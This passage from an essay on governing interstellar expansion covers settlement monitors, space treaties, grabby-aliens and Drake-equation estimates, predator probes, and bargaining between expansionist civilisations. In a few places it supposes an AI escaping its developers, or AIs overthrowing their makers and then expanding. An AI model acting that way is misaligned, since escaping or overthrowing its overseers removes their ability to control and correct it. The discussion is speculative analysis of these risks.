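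Designers could also build oversight into the probes, so that every new settlement starts with a monitor. Policing from a distance would be too slow. If the nearest neighbour is five light-years away, it learns of a violation five years later and needs at least another five to get there. No police force could undo vacuum decay, so a monitor would have to catch the preparations. Some of these would be hard to miss. One accelerator that *Destroying the universe* considers would be about 25 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Moon. Replicators would be harder to detect, because an ordinary factory might be able to build them.

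Another of Stone's readers proposed a monitor that looks only for such weapons, deletes everything else it sees and alerts the neighbours instead of acting alone. This would leave people more privacy than general surveillance. The monitor would still need goals that stay fixed for as long as the settlement lasts, and have to understand technology that the settlers might invent thousands of years later.

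If two goal-directed expanders agree before departure to take half of the reachable galaxies each, they no longer need to race, or to burn any of those galaxies for speed. They can inspect each other's probes only before launch, to check that the probes carry an instruction to keep to their own half. Someone who secretly sent extra probes could still arrive first in the other half, so each side would want a few fast probes of its own to claim its share. The agreement also wouldn't bind anyone who hadn't made it, such as an AI that had escaped from its developers.

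### Current law and proposals

Existing law covers very little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space and makes them responsible for supervising their companies' activities there. It also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies. But it sets no limits on self-replicating machines or on launches to other stars, and any state can withdraw on a year's notice.

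The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and treats the resources of the Moon and other bodies as the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than 20 states have joined it, and it applies only within the solar system. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, have more than 50 signatories but aren't legally binding. Under the Accords, extracting resources doesn't in itself count as claiming territory, and there are provisions for safety zones around operations. None of these agreements covers who, if anyone, may settle a distant galaxy.

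Proposals for interstellar settlement are more ambitious and much less developed. Ord would bind all settlements to a common constitution that forbids them to commit hostile acts, prepare advanced weapons for such acts or seize territory improperly. *Destroying the universe* concludes only that a complete free-for-all would be unwise if somebody could trigger vacuum decay. Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until humanity has worked out how to govern it, and use the time for a "long reflection", in which humanity would settle basic moral questions before doing anything irreversible.

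Stone then sets out what the eventual system of government would have to do:

- spread at least as fast as the settlers
- resist every attempt to overthrow, manipulate or avoid it
- know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale
- observe any activity that might lead there
- have the power to stop anyone who tries
- find emerging alien civilisations and bring them in or work with them.

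Stone says the middle requirements practically describe God. No institution could meet them with certainty. A system that met most of them could greatly reduce $p$, but with enough settlements even a tiny remaining risk would matter.

### What control might cost

Carlsmith accepts that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from pure expanders, but he is frank about the dangers. Whoever exercises that control has to foresee which values would win if left alone, and stop them from arising or growing too strong. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

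The control also has to last once it is established. Factions inside the government may fight, its values may drift, and conditions may change unexpectedly. Firms, ideas and institutions compete, as well as settlements, and it isn't clear which kinds of competition the government would have to suppress. Values that favour growth for its own sake can return if it suppresses too little, but suppressing too much stops people from learning and experimenting, and the government may end up like a guild that keeps out more capable competitors.

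People who favour control tend to compare an uncontrolled world with one in which control works as they hope. Suppose that uncontrolled expansion would preserve 60 per cent of the future's potential value, and that control would preserve all of it if it worked and none if tyrants captured it. Control would then be worthwhile only if it had more than a 60 per cent chance of working. These numbers are invented, but the form of control matters because it affects how much harm tyrants could do with it. They could do limited harm with a monitor that can only detect giant accelerators, but almost unlimited harm with a system that met Stone's requirements.

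### The case for staying at home

Some critics would avoid the problem by not expanding. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlements would grow apart in biology, culture and technology until they had little reason to trust one another. No government could keep order among them, because its messages and forces would take too long to arrive. Fear would push settlements to strike first, so Torres recommends delaying colonisation for as long as possible.

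Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, makes a related case in *Dark Skies* (2020), mostly about our own solar system. He argues that technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, and that independent colonies on other worlds could become enemies with such weapons. He would give up on large-scale settlement and use space mainly to help protect and govern the Earth.

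The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He takes the risk of suffering seriously but doubts that there would be a war of all against all. He worries more that such arguments will delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Defence dominance supports his doubt about war between distant settlements, because fear gives them less reason to strike first when attacks usually fail. The support is weaker within a single planetary system, the setting Deudney has most in mind, because attackers there have a better chance.

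Staying home for ever would give up nearly everything within reach, and the Earth won't stay habitable indefinitely. Waiting before expanding loses far less. Measured in today's distances, the edge of the reachable universe moves inwards by about one light-year every year. The reachable region has a radius of 16 billion light-years, so it loses about one part in five billion of its volume annually. A delay of 1,000 years would lose 0.00002 per cent of it, and a delay of a million years about 0.02 per cent. Some starlight would also go to waste, but if nobody else were expanding, a careful civilisation could reflect for a very long time with little loss.

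A society that decides to stay at home still has to stop all its members from leaving, though, including small groups like those Olson expects to launch probes in secret. It would need launch rules and inspections much like those for safe settlement, and it would have to maintain them for as long as it wanted everyone to stay.

A civilisation that chooses not to expand also cannot make that choice for others. Any other civilisation that expands will take the galaxies that the abstainers left alone, and may build the agents they hoped to prevent. Settling first and leaving monitors behind could stop some of this, but would bring back the risks of having many settlements. How long a civilisation can safely wait therefore depends on whether it has neighbours and how soon they could arrive.

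## Whether there are other civilisations within reach

If a civilisation has no neighbours within reach, the only expansionist agents it can meet are those that set out from its own worlds, and it has to deal with them without allies. If it does have neighbours, it may lose territory by waiting, but it may also find allies among them.

Two expanding civilisations can meet halfway, so the region "within reach" is larger than the region either could settle alone. On the figures in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017), two civilisations that began expanding today at almost the speed of light could meet if they started up to 33 billion light-years apart. We could therefore meet a civilisation from anywhere in a region eight times the volume of the reachable universe.

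### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far away other expanding civilisations are. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. The definition doesn't depend on what the civilisation wants, so a pure expander, a paperclip maximiser and a civilisation that settles galaxies to protect them could all be grabby.

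The model has three parameters. The first is a power, $n$, that describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. In 1983 Brandon Carter suggested that evolution has to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step within a time $T$ is roughly proportional to $T$. A planet needs all $n$ of them, so the chances multiply:

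$$P \propto T^{\,n}$$

The same rule describes cancer, which typically starts when a single cell has collected six or seven rare mutations.

Hanson and colleagues estimate $n$ from the timing of events on Earth. In the model, planets that complete all the hard steps take about the same time on each, on average, however much the steps differ in difficulty, and have about that much habitable time left at the end. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting $5.4/(n+1)$ equal to 1.1 gives about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and using that interval instead gives between 12 and 13 steps. Two intervals from one planet are weak evidence, and Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

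The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from a single date, the present, which is 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years, so they treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. They argue that the date is evidence even if humanity never expands.

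The third parameter is the speed of expansion. When a grabby civilisation begins, others like it already hold, on average, a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see their territories as patches of altered sky, typically much larger than the full Moon. Astronomers have found no such patches. But if the frontier moves at nearly the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light from it, so very few civilisations see it before it reaches them. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

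"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" infers that grabby civilisations exist from humanity's apparently early arrival. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them around 2,000 times as long. If producing a civilisation takes six very unlikely "hard steps", a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one, so most civilisations should arise on long-lived planets in the far future. The paper calculates that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival by setting a deadline. If they will soon fill the universe and prevent new civilisations from arising, any civilisation like ours has to appear before then, and our date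 is not unusual.

On these estimates, roughly one grabby civilisation arises per million galaxies. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet another grabby civilisation after 200 million to two billion years. If there are six hard steps and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1 per cent.

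A careful civilisation could therefore wait quite a long time before expanding. If it and its neighbour both expand at half the speed of light and would meet in 500 million years, a delay of a million years moves their border 250,000 light-years closer to its home, ignoring the expansion of space. Its territory would otherwise be about 250 million light-years in radius, so even with such neighbours on every side, it would lose only about 0.3 per cent of its volume.

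One of the model's results fits the evidence badly, though. In the same case, more than three-quarters of new grabby civilisations can already see another one in their sky. We see none, so we would be in the minority, although faster expansion would make our empty sky less unusual.

The model implies that few quiet civilisations, which stay at home, are close enough to be partners against grabby ones, which expand. We should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever arisen in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one. To expect one there now, the ratio must be more than ten million to one, if each civilisation lasts a million years. So we probably have a quiet neighbour only if almost no civilisation ever becomes grabby, which would be a bad sign for humanity's own chances of expanding.

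### Whether humanity is early

In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and found that its results depend heavily on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who might have existed, which favours theories in which many observers are in your position. Cook finds it almost certain on this assumption that the part of the universe we could affect will contain many grabby civilisations. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random draw from a chosen group of observers who actually exist. Cook is then about 85 per cent confident that there will be no grabby civilisations in that region. Hanson and colleagues also used a form of self-sampling but reached the opposite conclusion.

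Cook thinks they went wrong by changing the comparison group partway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, then call humanity early by comparing it with civilisations on every kind of planet. Humanity isn't especially early within the first group. In the wider group, our living on a short-lived planet is evidence that there are few hard steps. Cook illustrates this with a universe in which half the planets last five billion years and half last 100 billion. If we appeared on a short-lived planet after 4.5 billion years, one hard step would be about ten times as probable as two, and over 150 times as probable as three.

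In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the original paper had already made this point that, without a deadline, one has to assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets. He added that Cook's starting assumptions favour both. Cook's main estimate for the longest time any planet stays habitable has a median of about ten billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

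Much therefore depends on whether advanced life can arise around small, long-lived stars. Violent flares may hit their planets, and many of these planets probably keep one side permanently facing the star. Hanson and colleagues answer that these conditions rule out only life that develops much as it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems. Cook agrees that the question matters. If such planets can certainly support advanced life, even self-sampling makes grabby civilisations likely.

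### A large chance that we are alone

An empty sky may not need any special explanation. The Fermi paradox usually starts from the Drake equation for $N$, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the share of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. $L$ is the number of years they remain detectable.

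Most people estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying together a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that this can be badly misleading. Suppose the chance of a civilisation around each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. This is because several factors are small at once in some of the draws, which makes their product far smaller than one in a billion.

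Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombine published guesses for the terms of the Drake equation and get a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they use their own estimates of the uncertainty instead, these chances rise to 52 and 38 per cent. In this second calculation, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, because a few very optimistic draws dominate it, but the median is 0.32.

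They then take account of the fact that nobody has found anyone.

| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-spanning civilisation among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
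| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence from nearby stars hardly changes the results. The last row shows a much larger change because it is based on the assumption that other civilisations would have settled the galaxy if they had existed. Anyone who accepts the case for cheap self-replicating probes should give that row the most weight.

The result depends mainly on the share of habitable planets where life begins. Sandberg and colleagues centre their estimate on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, but give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance of an empty galaxy is 41 per cent. Someone confident that life starts easily would reject such a wide spread, and most of the result with it. Astronomers would have strong grounds to do the same if they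 found life that had begun independently on another planet.

Hanson and Sandberg disagree less than they seem to. Both think the Milky Way is probably empty apart from us, unless quiet civilisations vastly outnumber grabby ones, but they differ over the next million galaxies. Carlsmith leans towards Sandberg's side, since he thinks the most natural reading of the evidence is that there is nobody else in the part of the universe we can see or affect.

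### How far away a visible expander would be

In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2018) supposes that on the order of one in ten civilisations that fill their own galaxy would go on to others, since they have already shown that they are able and willing to expand. If such expanders were common, one would have occupied the Milky Way before humans evolved. Our presence in an untouched galaxy therefore limits how often they can arise.

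Olson works through 81 cases, varying the speed of expansion from 10 to 90 per cent of light speed, how late humanity arose compared with other civilisations, and how the rate at which life appears has changed over time. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look out to at least 250 million light-years, and often much farther, to expect to see even one galaxy-spanning civilisation. When expanders travel at 90 per cent of light speed, the expected number is below one however far astronomers look. The few cases with many visible neighbours assume that humanity is improbably late and the expanders are improbably slow.

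The largest survey so far looked for waste heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found no galaxy whose inhabitants use more than 85 per cent of its starlight. Olson's figures imply that the survey didn't reach far enough to expect a detection. The result is fairly good evidence against there being many such civilisations nearby, but almost no evidence against expansionist civilisations a billion light-years away. Olson concedes that the conclusions would need revising if only one galaxy-spanning civilisation in a thousand expanded beyond its own galaxy.

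If astronomers did find one, humanity would probably have lost a good deal of territory already. Suppose they saw an expansion just beginning three billion light-years away, and humanity set out the same day at the same speed. At 90 per cent of light speed, the other civilisation's frontier would already have covered 90 per cent of the way here. Olson's formula for the final border then gives these results:

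| Speed of both civilisations (share of light speed) | Humanity's share of the volume it would have had alone |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

Above about three-quarters of light speed, faster probes would leave humanity with less space in total, because they would help the neighbouring civilisation with the head start more than they would help humanity. With two such neighbours, 90 degrees apart in the sky and each three billion light-years away, humanity would run into a border in every direction if everyone travelled faster than 76 per cent of light speed.

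### Whether a rogue AI could explain the silence

An expanding AI would be as visible as the civilisation that built it would have been. So the popular suggestion that civilisations tend to build a superintelligence that destroys them can't explain why we see nobody if the AI then expands. Olson points out in the 2017 paper that even if aliens were mostly monks who had given up worldly gain, an accident with a carelessly designed superintelligence could be one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe. We might not see such an AI coming if it travelled at nearly the speed of light, but the same is true of any expanding civilisation.

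AI could account for the silence only if it also kept civilisations from expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes two proposals of this kind. Michael Garrett suggests that AI may destroy civilisations before they settle other planets. Sergey Popov suggests that civilisations will leave their big decisions to AI, which will reject galactic expansion if prestige or romance is the main reason for it.

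Garrett's proposal works only if the AI almost always either perishes with its makers or wants very little, like the superintelligence in Gallow's example that only wants to deliver milk. Sandberg and colleagues note that the paradox would hardly be weaker if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves. Resources are useful for so many goals that it would be strange if AIs regularly overthrew their makers and then almost never expanded.

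The silence is also poor evidence about humanity's chances of surviving AI. Sandberg and colleagues are far less certain about how life begins than about how long civilisations last, so the absence of visible civilisations mainly makes them think that life is rare, and barely changes their estimate of how long civilisations survive. They say this would change if uncertainty about the earlier steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude.

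### Expansion that nobody would notice

Ivliev, an independent researcher, disagrees with Popov's view that rational AI would stay at home. He argues that once machines can run and repair an industry in space by themselves, sending backups to other stars would take so few resources and be so useful that at least one civilisation would do it. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed has about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collectors near Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could reach all of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

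These outposts would be hard to see. Ivliev imagines small archives, observatories and stores of genetic material that hibernate most of the time and use little power. If most expansion is like this, the lack of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nobody is expanding, and the grabby aliens model loses the basis for its estimate of how fast civilisations expand, one of its three estimates. Hanson and colleagues allow for this in part. If grabby civilisations change their territory in ways we have overlooked, the rest of the model still works, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky. Quiet settlers who let new civilisations grow up undisturbed among them would be a bigger problem, because there would be no deadline for new civilisations to appear and the model couldn't explain why humanity is early.

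Ivliev doesn't think such settlers are here. He argues that even quiet probes should have left something in the solar system, so probably no old civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us. But he says searches for alien artefacts remain underdeveloped, so their failure to find any is not yet strong evidence that there are none.

The possibility of quiet expansion affects estimates of how many neighbours we have more than it affects the danger from expansionist agents. An agent that uses the energy of a whole galaxy must give off waste heat, so a pure expander would not stay quiet for long. Machines that had sat unnoticed in our galaxy for millions of years would more likely belong to an agent with satiable goals. The exception is a replicator that lies dormant until the time is right, which would look just like one of Ivliev's archives from a distance.

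### Who we would be likely to meet

Any civilisation we meet is unlikely to be typical. Suppose that 999 civilisations in every 1,000 occupy one galaxy each and the other occupies a million. An inhabited galaxy chosen at random then has a 99.9 per cent chance of belonging to the expander, even though 99.9 per cent of civilisations never left their own galaxy. Expanders are also the only ones that would come to us. Astronomical surveys have a similar bias. Olson finds that a survey that reaches only a few billion light-years is most likely to detect civilisations that began farther away and have expanded into view.

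This selection favours size and speed, which both hostile and peaceful expanders can have. A careful civilisation that settled a million galaxies to keep them from pure expanders would be as easy to run into as a pure expander that held the same number. Pure expanders would be more common among the civilisations we meet only if their values made them faster or more numerous, and Sandberg's work on probes suggests that using up resources adds little speed between galaxies. Any coalition would therefore consist mostly of civilisations that had themselves expanded before meeting at their borders.

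## What civilisations in contact could do together

A coalition against expansionist agents could begin by banning their construction. In the early 1980s, scientists argued over a simpler ban that would have covered all self-replicating probes, whatever their purpose.

### Whether everyone would hold back

Tipler argued in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1980) that a civilisation need build only a few self-replicating probes, whose descendants would fill the galaxy within about 300 million years at no further cost to the makers. If the makers wanted attention, they could make the probes impossible to miss. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes Tipler's suggestion that one could put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit around an inhabited planet. Since nobody has seen such a probe, Tipler concluded that we are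 alone.

Sagan and Newman called Tipler's argument solipsistic in 1983. They held that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they reasoned that the probes would spread unchecked and endanger both their makers and any species they met. The physicist Gregory Benford had made a similar case a year earlier in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters in Physics Today about Tipler's views. Benford expected wise societies to keep their machines within a few hundred parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) of home, in which case the galaxy might contain thousands of separate "spheres of self-interest".

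Tipler anticipated this objection in his 1980 paper, according to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). He conceded that copying errors could be dangerous, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from working. Wiley thinks a checksum might be enough. This is a number calculated from the probe's instructions, which no longer matches if they change.

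That is a fair answer to the fear of accidents, but it doesn't help against someone who wants the probes to run wild. Wiley considers three kinds of builder whose probes might run out of control: a malevolent civilisation that releases a dangerous replicator on purpose, a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that builds one recklessly, and a very advanced one that sends out brilliant machines to explore the galaxy peacefully. He thinks Sagan and Newman had the reckless builders in mind, while Tipler was imagining the brilliant machines, which Wiley expects to recognise any seriously faulty offspring. He sets malevolence aside because neither side was discussing it, but a coalition would have to plan for it.

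Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, finds no clear winner in the dispute but calls Sagan's sociological explanations weak. They work only if everyone holds back. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that a galactic ban would work, because civilisations aren't unified and, with good enough technology, a very small group could build a probe illegally. Tipler's estimates suggest a ban would be even harder to enforce. In his reply to the letters in *Physics Today*, he put the price of a slow probe at between 3 and 30 billion dollars. Some individuals now own that much, even after adjusting for inflation.

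### Hunting probes with other probes

A coalition would therefore need a way to remove probes already launched, and it might send machines to destroy them. Forgan's simulations give some idea of how that would go, although he ran them to test the suggestion that some probes mutate into predators. These would take other probes apart for material and so keep probes too rare for us to notice.

Forgan placed prey and predators around 500 stars, with probes travelling between neighbouring stars. At each star, the numbers follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits:

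$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right) - d_R R P, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b_P P R - d_P P$$

Here $R$ and $P$ are the numbers of prey and predators in thousands, and $K$ is the number of prey the star's resources can support. The prey multiply at the rate $b_R$, and $d_R$ measures how fast predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate set by $b_P$ when they have prey to consume, and break down at the rate $d_P$.

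Predator numbers stop changing when the number of prey at each star, $R$, equals $d_P/b_P$. With the values in Forgan's main run, that leaves 1,000 prey at each star, where 20,000 could live. The predators run short of food after removing 95 per cent of the prey, so half a million of the original probes survive across the 500 stars. Forgan concludes that predators can't explain why we see no probes. They would also be a poor way to police probes, because a single survivor can start the process again.

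Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant probe would probably still be able to use asteroids and other raw material. They let the predators multiply without prey and write the equation for the prey as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(\alpha - B - \beta y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of prey and predators, $\alpha$ is the growth rate of the prey, $B$ is the rate at which they mutate into predators, and $\beta$ measures predation. Since $y$ keeps growing whatever happens to the prey, the bracket eventually turns negative and the prey die out. But the predators then spread through the galaxy about as fast as the original probes would have done. A coalition that released self-replicating hunters could get rid of one plague of replicators and be left with another.

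One reader of Centauri Dreams imagines a cautious civilisation that builds hunters to destroy both the probes and their makers. The targets would struggle to tell these hunters from Saberhagen's Berserkers.

Hunters that could feed only on other probes would stay limited in number. Chen and colleagues consider this a fault because they assume that the makers want their probes to multiply. They advise against linking a probe's search for material to its ability to recognise its relatives, since one mutation might then produce predators that eat only other probes. A coalition might choose that design, but by Forgan's figures its hunters would leave survivors. It could avoid this by supplying hunters from factories at every star, but it would then have to settle every star.

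The hunters also have to be ahead of the expanding front. Wiley points out that one probe can't easily chase down another between the stars, and that hunters have to stop and copy themselves just as their prey do. From behind, they would never catch up with a front that is moving outwards in all directions at top speed.

### What a warning makes possible

Coalition members ahead of a front could share warnings, pool their defences, deny the front resources, try to contain it, or threaten retaliation. The speed of light limits all of these. Suppose an expansionist agent sets out from near one member, which immediately warns another member 100 million light-years away. The warning-time formula for projectiles also applies to fronts, so it gives the time between the warning's arrival and the front's. This calculation ignores the expansion of space, which makes little difference over this distance.

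| Speed of the front (share of light speed) | Time between the warning and the front | Distance to the front when the warning arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 million years | 50 million light-years |
| 90% | 11 million years | 10 million light-years |
| 99% | 1 million years | 1 million light-years |
| 99.9% | 100,000 years | 100,000 light-years |

Eleven million years, or even one million, is ample time to fortify a galaxy, since builders travelling at half the speed of light can cross the Milky Way in 200,000 years. But a civilisation that has only 100,000 years and hasn't yet left its planetary system would barely have time to reach the far side of its galaxy.

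A warning can't arrive before the light from the launch, but it can explain what distant astronomers are seeing and report launches too faint for them to see. The receivers would have to act before they could check the warning. Fortifying their own galaxy would be sensible even if they half suspected a lie, because it would also make them safer from the liar.

Civilisations 100 million light years apart could not send each other help in time, because a call would take 100 million years to arrive and a relief fleet at 99 per cent of light speed would take another 101 million. They could strengthen each other's defences mainly by sharing knowledge, such as sensor designs and methods of finding dormant probes. This could help more than ships would, because a defender with poor technology is in more danger than one with few galaxies. But a flaw in a shared design would expose every civilisation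 that used it, and a treacherous one could put a flaw there deliberately.

Denying resources to the front would be difficult. Dismantling a star like the Sun using only its own light would take tens of millions of years, longer than the warning defenders would have of a front moving at 90 per cent of light speed. Planets and asteroids, which probes need to build anything, could be dismantled much faster, but defenders would still have to guard the material. In practice, a member denies a galaxy to the front by settling it first and staying there. If the member's probes are as fast as this front, they can reach galaxies first only within about five million light-years on the side facing the front, but can keep ahead of it on the opposite side.

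A coalition would have little chance of containing an agent that had begun to spread between galaxies. The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe fly straight to their targets without stopping, so a ring of guarded galaxies would stop only the probes that tried to land in the ring. To contain an agent with the fastest of those probes, the coalition would have to hold all 4.1 billion galaxies that the probes could reach. It could realistically contain an agent still confined to one planetary system, if a member was nearby.

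Retaliation is slower still. If the attacker, the victim and the avenger are each 100 million light-years apart, the avenger sees the attack after 100 million years, and its beams take another 100 million to reach the attacker. An agent that values each year one ten-millionth less than the year before would give a punishment 200 million years away about two billionths of its full weight. A perfectly patient agent might take the threat seriously, but only if it believed that the avenger would carry it out. It would have reason to doubt this, because by the time the avenger could strike, the victim would be long past saving and the attacker's fortified galaxy would be hard to hurt. Members could build weapons that retaliate automatically, but a false alarm would start a war that nobody could call off in time.

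### One club or many cliques

Since members can't consult one another in an emergency, they would have to rely on rules that everyone already knew. Forgan has also studied whether the civilisations of one galaxy would share any rules, in connection with the zoo hypothesis, the idea that other civilisations have agreed to leave Earth alone. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) had pointed out that a single civilisation, or a single group of them, would undermine the agreement if it had a different policy.

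Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, scattered imaginary civilisations at random through a ring of habitable stars and gave each one a starting date and a lifetime. He counted two civilisations as connected if a signal from the older could reach the younger's home before the younger emerged, which requires

$$c\,\Delta t > d$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between their starting dates and $d$ the distance between them. They also had to exist long enough to communicate. A younger civilisation that meets this test grows up under the older one's influence and may adopt its rules. The earliest civilisation leads the first group, which takes in everyone connected to it, and those left over form groups of their own in the same way.

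When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their starting dates had a standard deviation of a million years, they formed about three groups, even if there were more than 1,000 of them. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilisation was alone unless there were more than 300. Forgan gives two figures for how long civilisations must last to form a single club: about 250,000 years in his results for 500 civilisations, and well over a million in his conclusion, where he adds that they must all arise fairly close together in time.

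These limits arise largely because civilisations die out. If AI can keep institutions stable for millions of years, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, a single order within one galaxy looks easier to establish than Forgan suggests. If an early civilisation lasted indefinitely and broadcast its rules, the broadcasts would reach the whole ring in about 65,000 years, and almost every civilisation that emerged later would be receiving them from the start.

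Longevity does much less to connect civilisations in different galaxies. Two civilisations a billion light-years apart are connected only if one arose more than a billion years before the other. If neighbours are as rare as Hanson and colleagues estimate, many of them would meet with no shared rules. Forgan expects separate cliques of civilisations to have very different views of the rights and responsibilities of sentient beings, and he thinks a uniform policy would most likely come from political or military pressure.

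A defensive coalition can tolerate more disagreement than a zoo can, because one message to Earth ends the zoo. A clique can fortify its own galaxies whatever other cliques do, but it can't stop them from creating expansionist agents.

### A bargain with an expander

Civilisations might also negotiate a settlement with an expander they meet. Suppose the expander and a rival both claim the same 100 galaxies. The expander has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would destroy 30 of the galaxies and leave the other 70 to the winner.

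A goal-directed expander with linear goals expects to get 60 per cent of 70 galaxies from the war, or 42, so it would accept any larger share in peace. Its rival expects 40 per cent, or 28, and would rather concede up to 72 than fight. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives the expander between 42 and 72 galaxies. The difference between those limits is the 30 galaxies they save by not fighting.

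A pure expander may count all 30 burnt galaxies as a gain, because it values consumption regardless of who does the consuming. If so, the war is worth 72 galaxies to it (42 plus 30), and it would accept no fewer in a deal. Its rival would concede at most 72, so no deal can make both of them better off.

That result depends on the pure expander counting every burnt galaxy in full. Let $p$ be its chance of winning, $b$ the share of the prize that the war burns, and $\theta$ the fraction of that burnt share that it counts as a gain. Peace then has to give it at least

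$$p(1-b) + \theta b$$

and the range of possible deals has a width of $(1-\theta)b$. If it counts only the galaxies that it burns itself, and that is half of them, it would settle for 57, and any share between 57 and 72 would work. An agent that values its own size and doesn't care about burnt matter has $\theta = 0$ and bargains just like a paperclip maximiser.

Allies help by lowering $p$, the expander's chance of winning. If they reduce it from 60 to 20 per cent, a goal-directed expander accepts 14 galaxies instead of 42. A pure expander that counts everything burnt still gains nothing from a deal, but its demand falls from 72 galaxies to 44.

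Satiable goals make far more difference. An agent might value $x$ galaxies at $x/(x+1)$, as in the earlier example. If fighting gave it a 60 per cent chance of 70 galaxies and otherwise nothing, it would accept about one and a half galaxies instead. A coalition could offer that to a great many such agents.

### Promises that nobody can check

The rival also has to know what kind of agent it faces. A goal-directed expander that would accept 42 galaxies could pretend to be a pure expander and hold out for nearly 72. It might have to burn some galaxies just to be convincing, which would reduce its gain. A rival that wrongly assumes an expander is pretending ends up at war.

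A border is the easiest thing to agree on, because each side can see whether the other has crossed it. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, neither side has to trust the other much. Promises about what happens deep inside a territory are much less reliable, because they are harder to check. If a partner 100 million light-years away is building weapons or mistreating the minds under its control, someone at the border won't see it for 100 million years. Negotiators who ask a home government at that distance for instructions would wait 200 million years for a reply. Any agreement they sign is reliable only if the people or machines back home still have the same goals. Digital error correction might help keep those goals stable, but outsiders couldn't easily confirm that it had.

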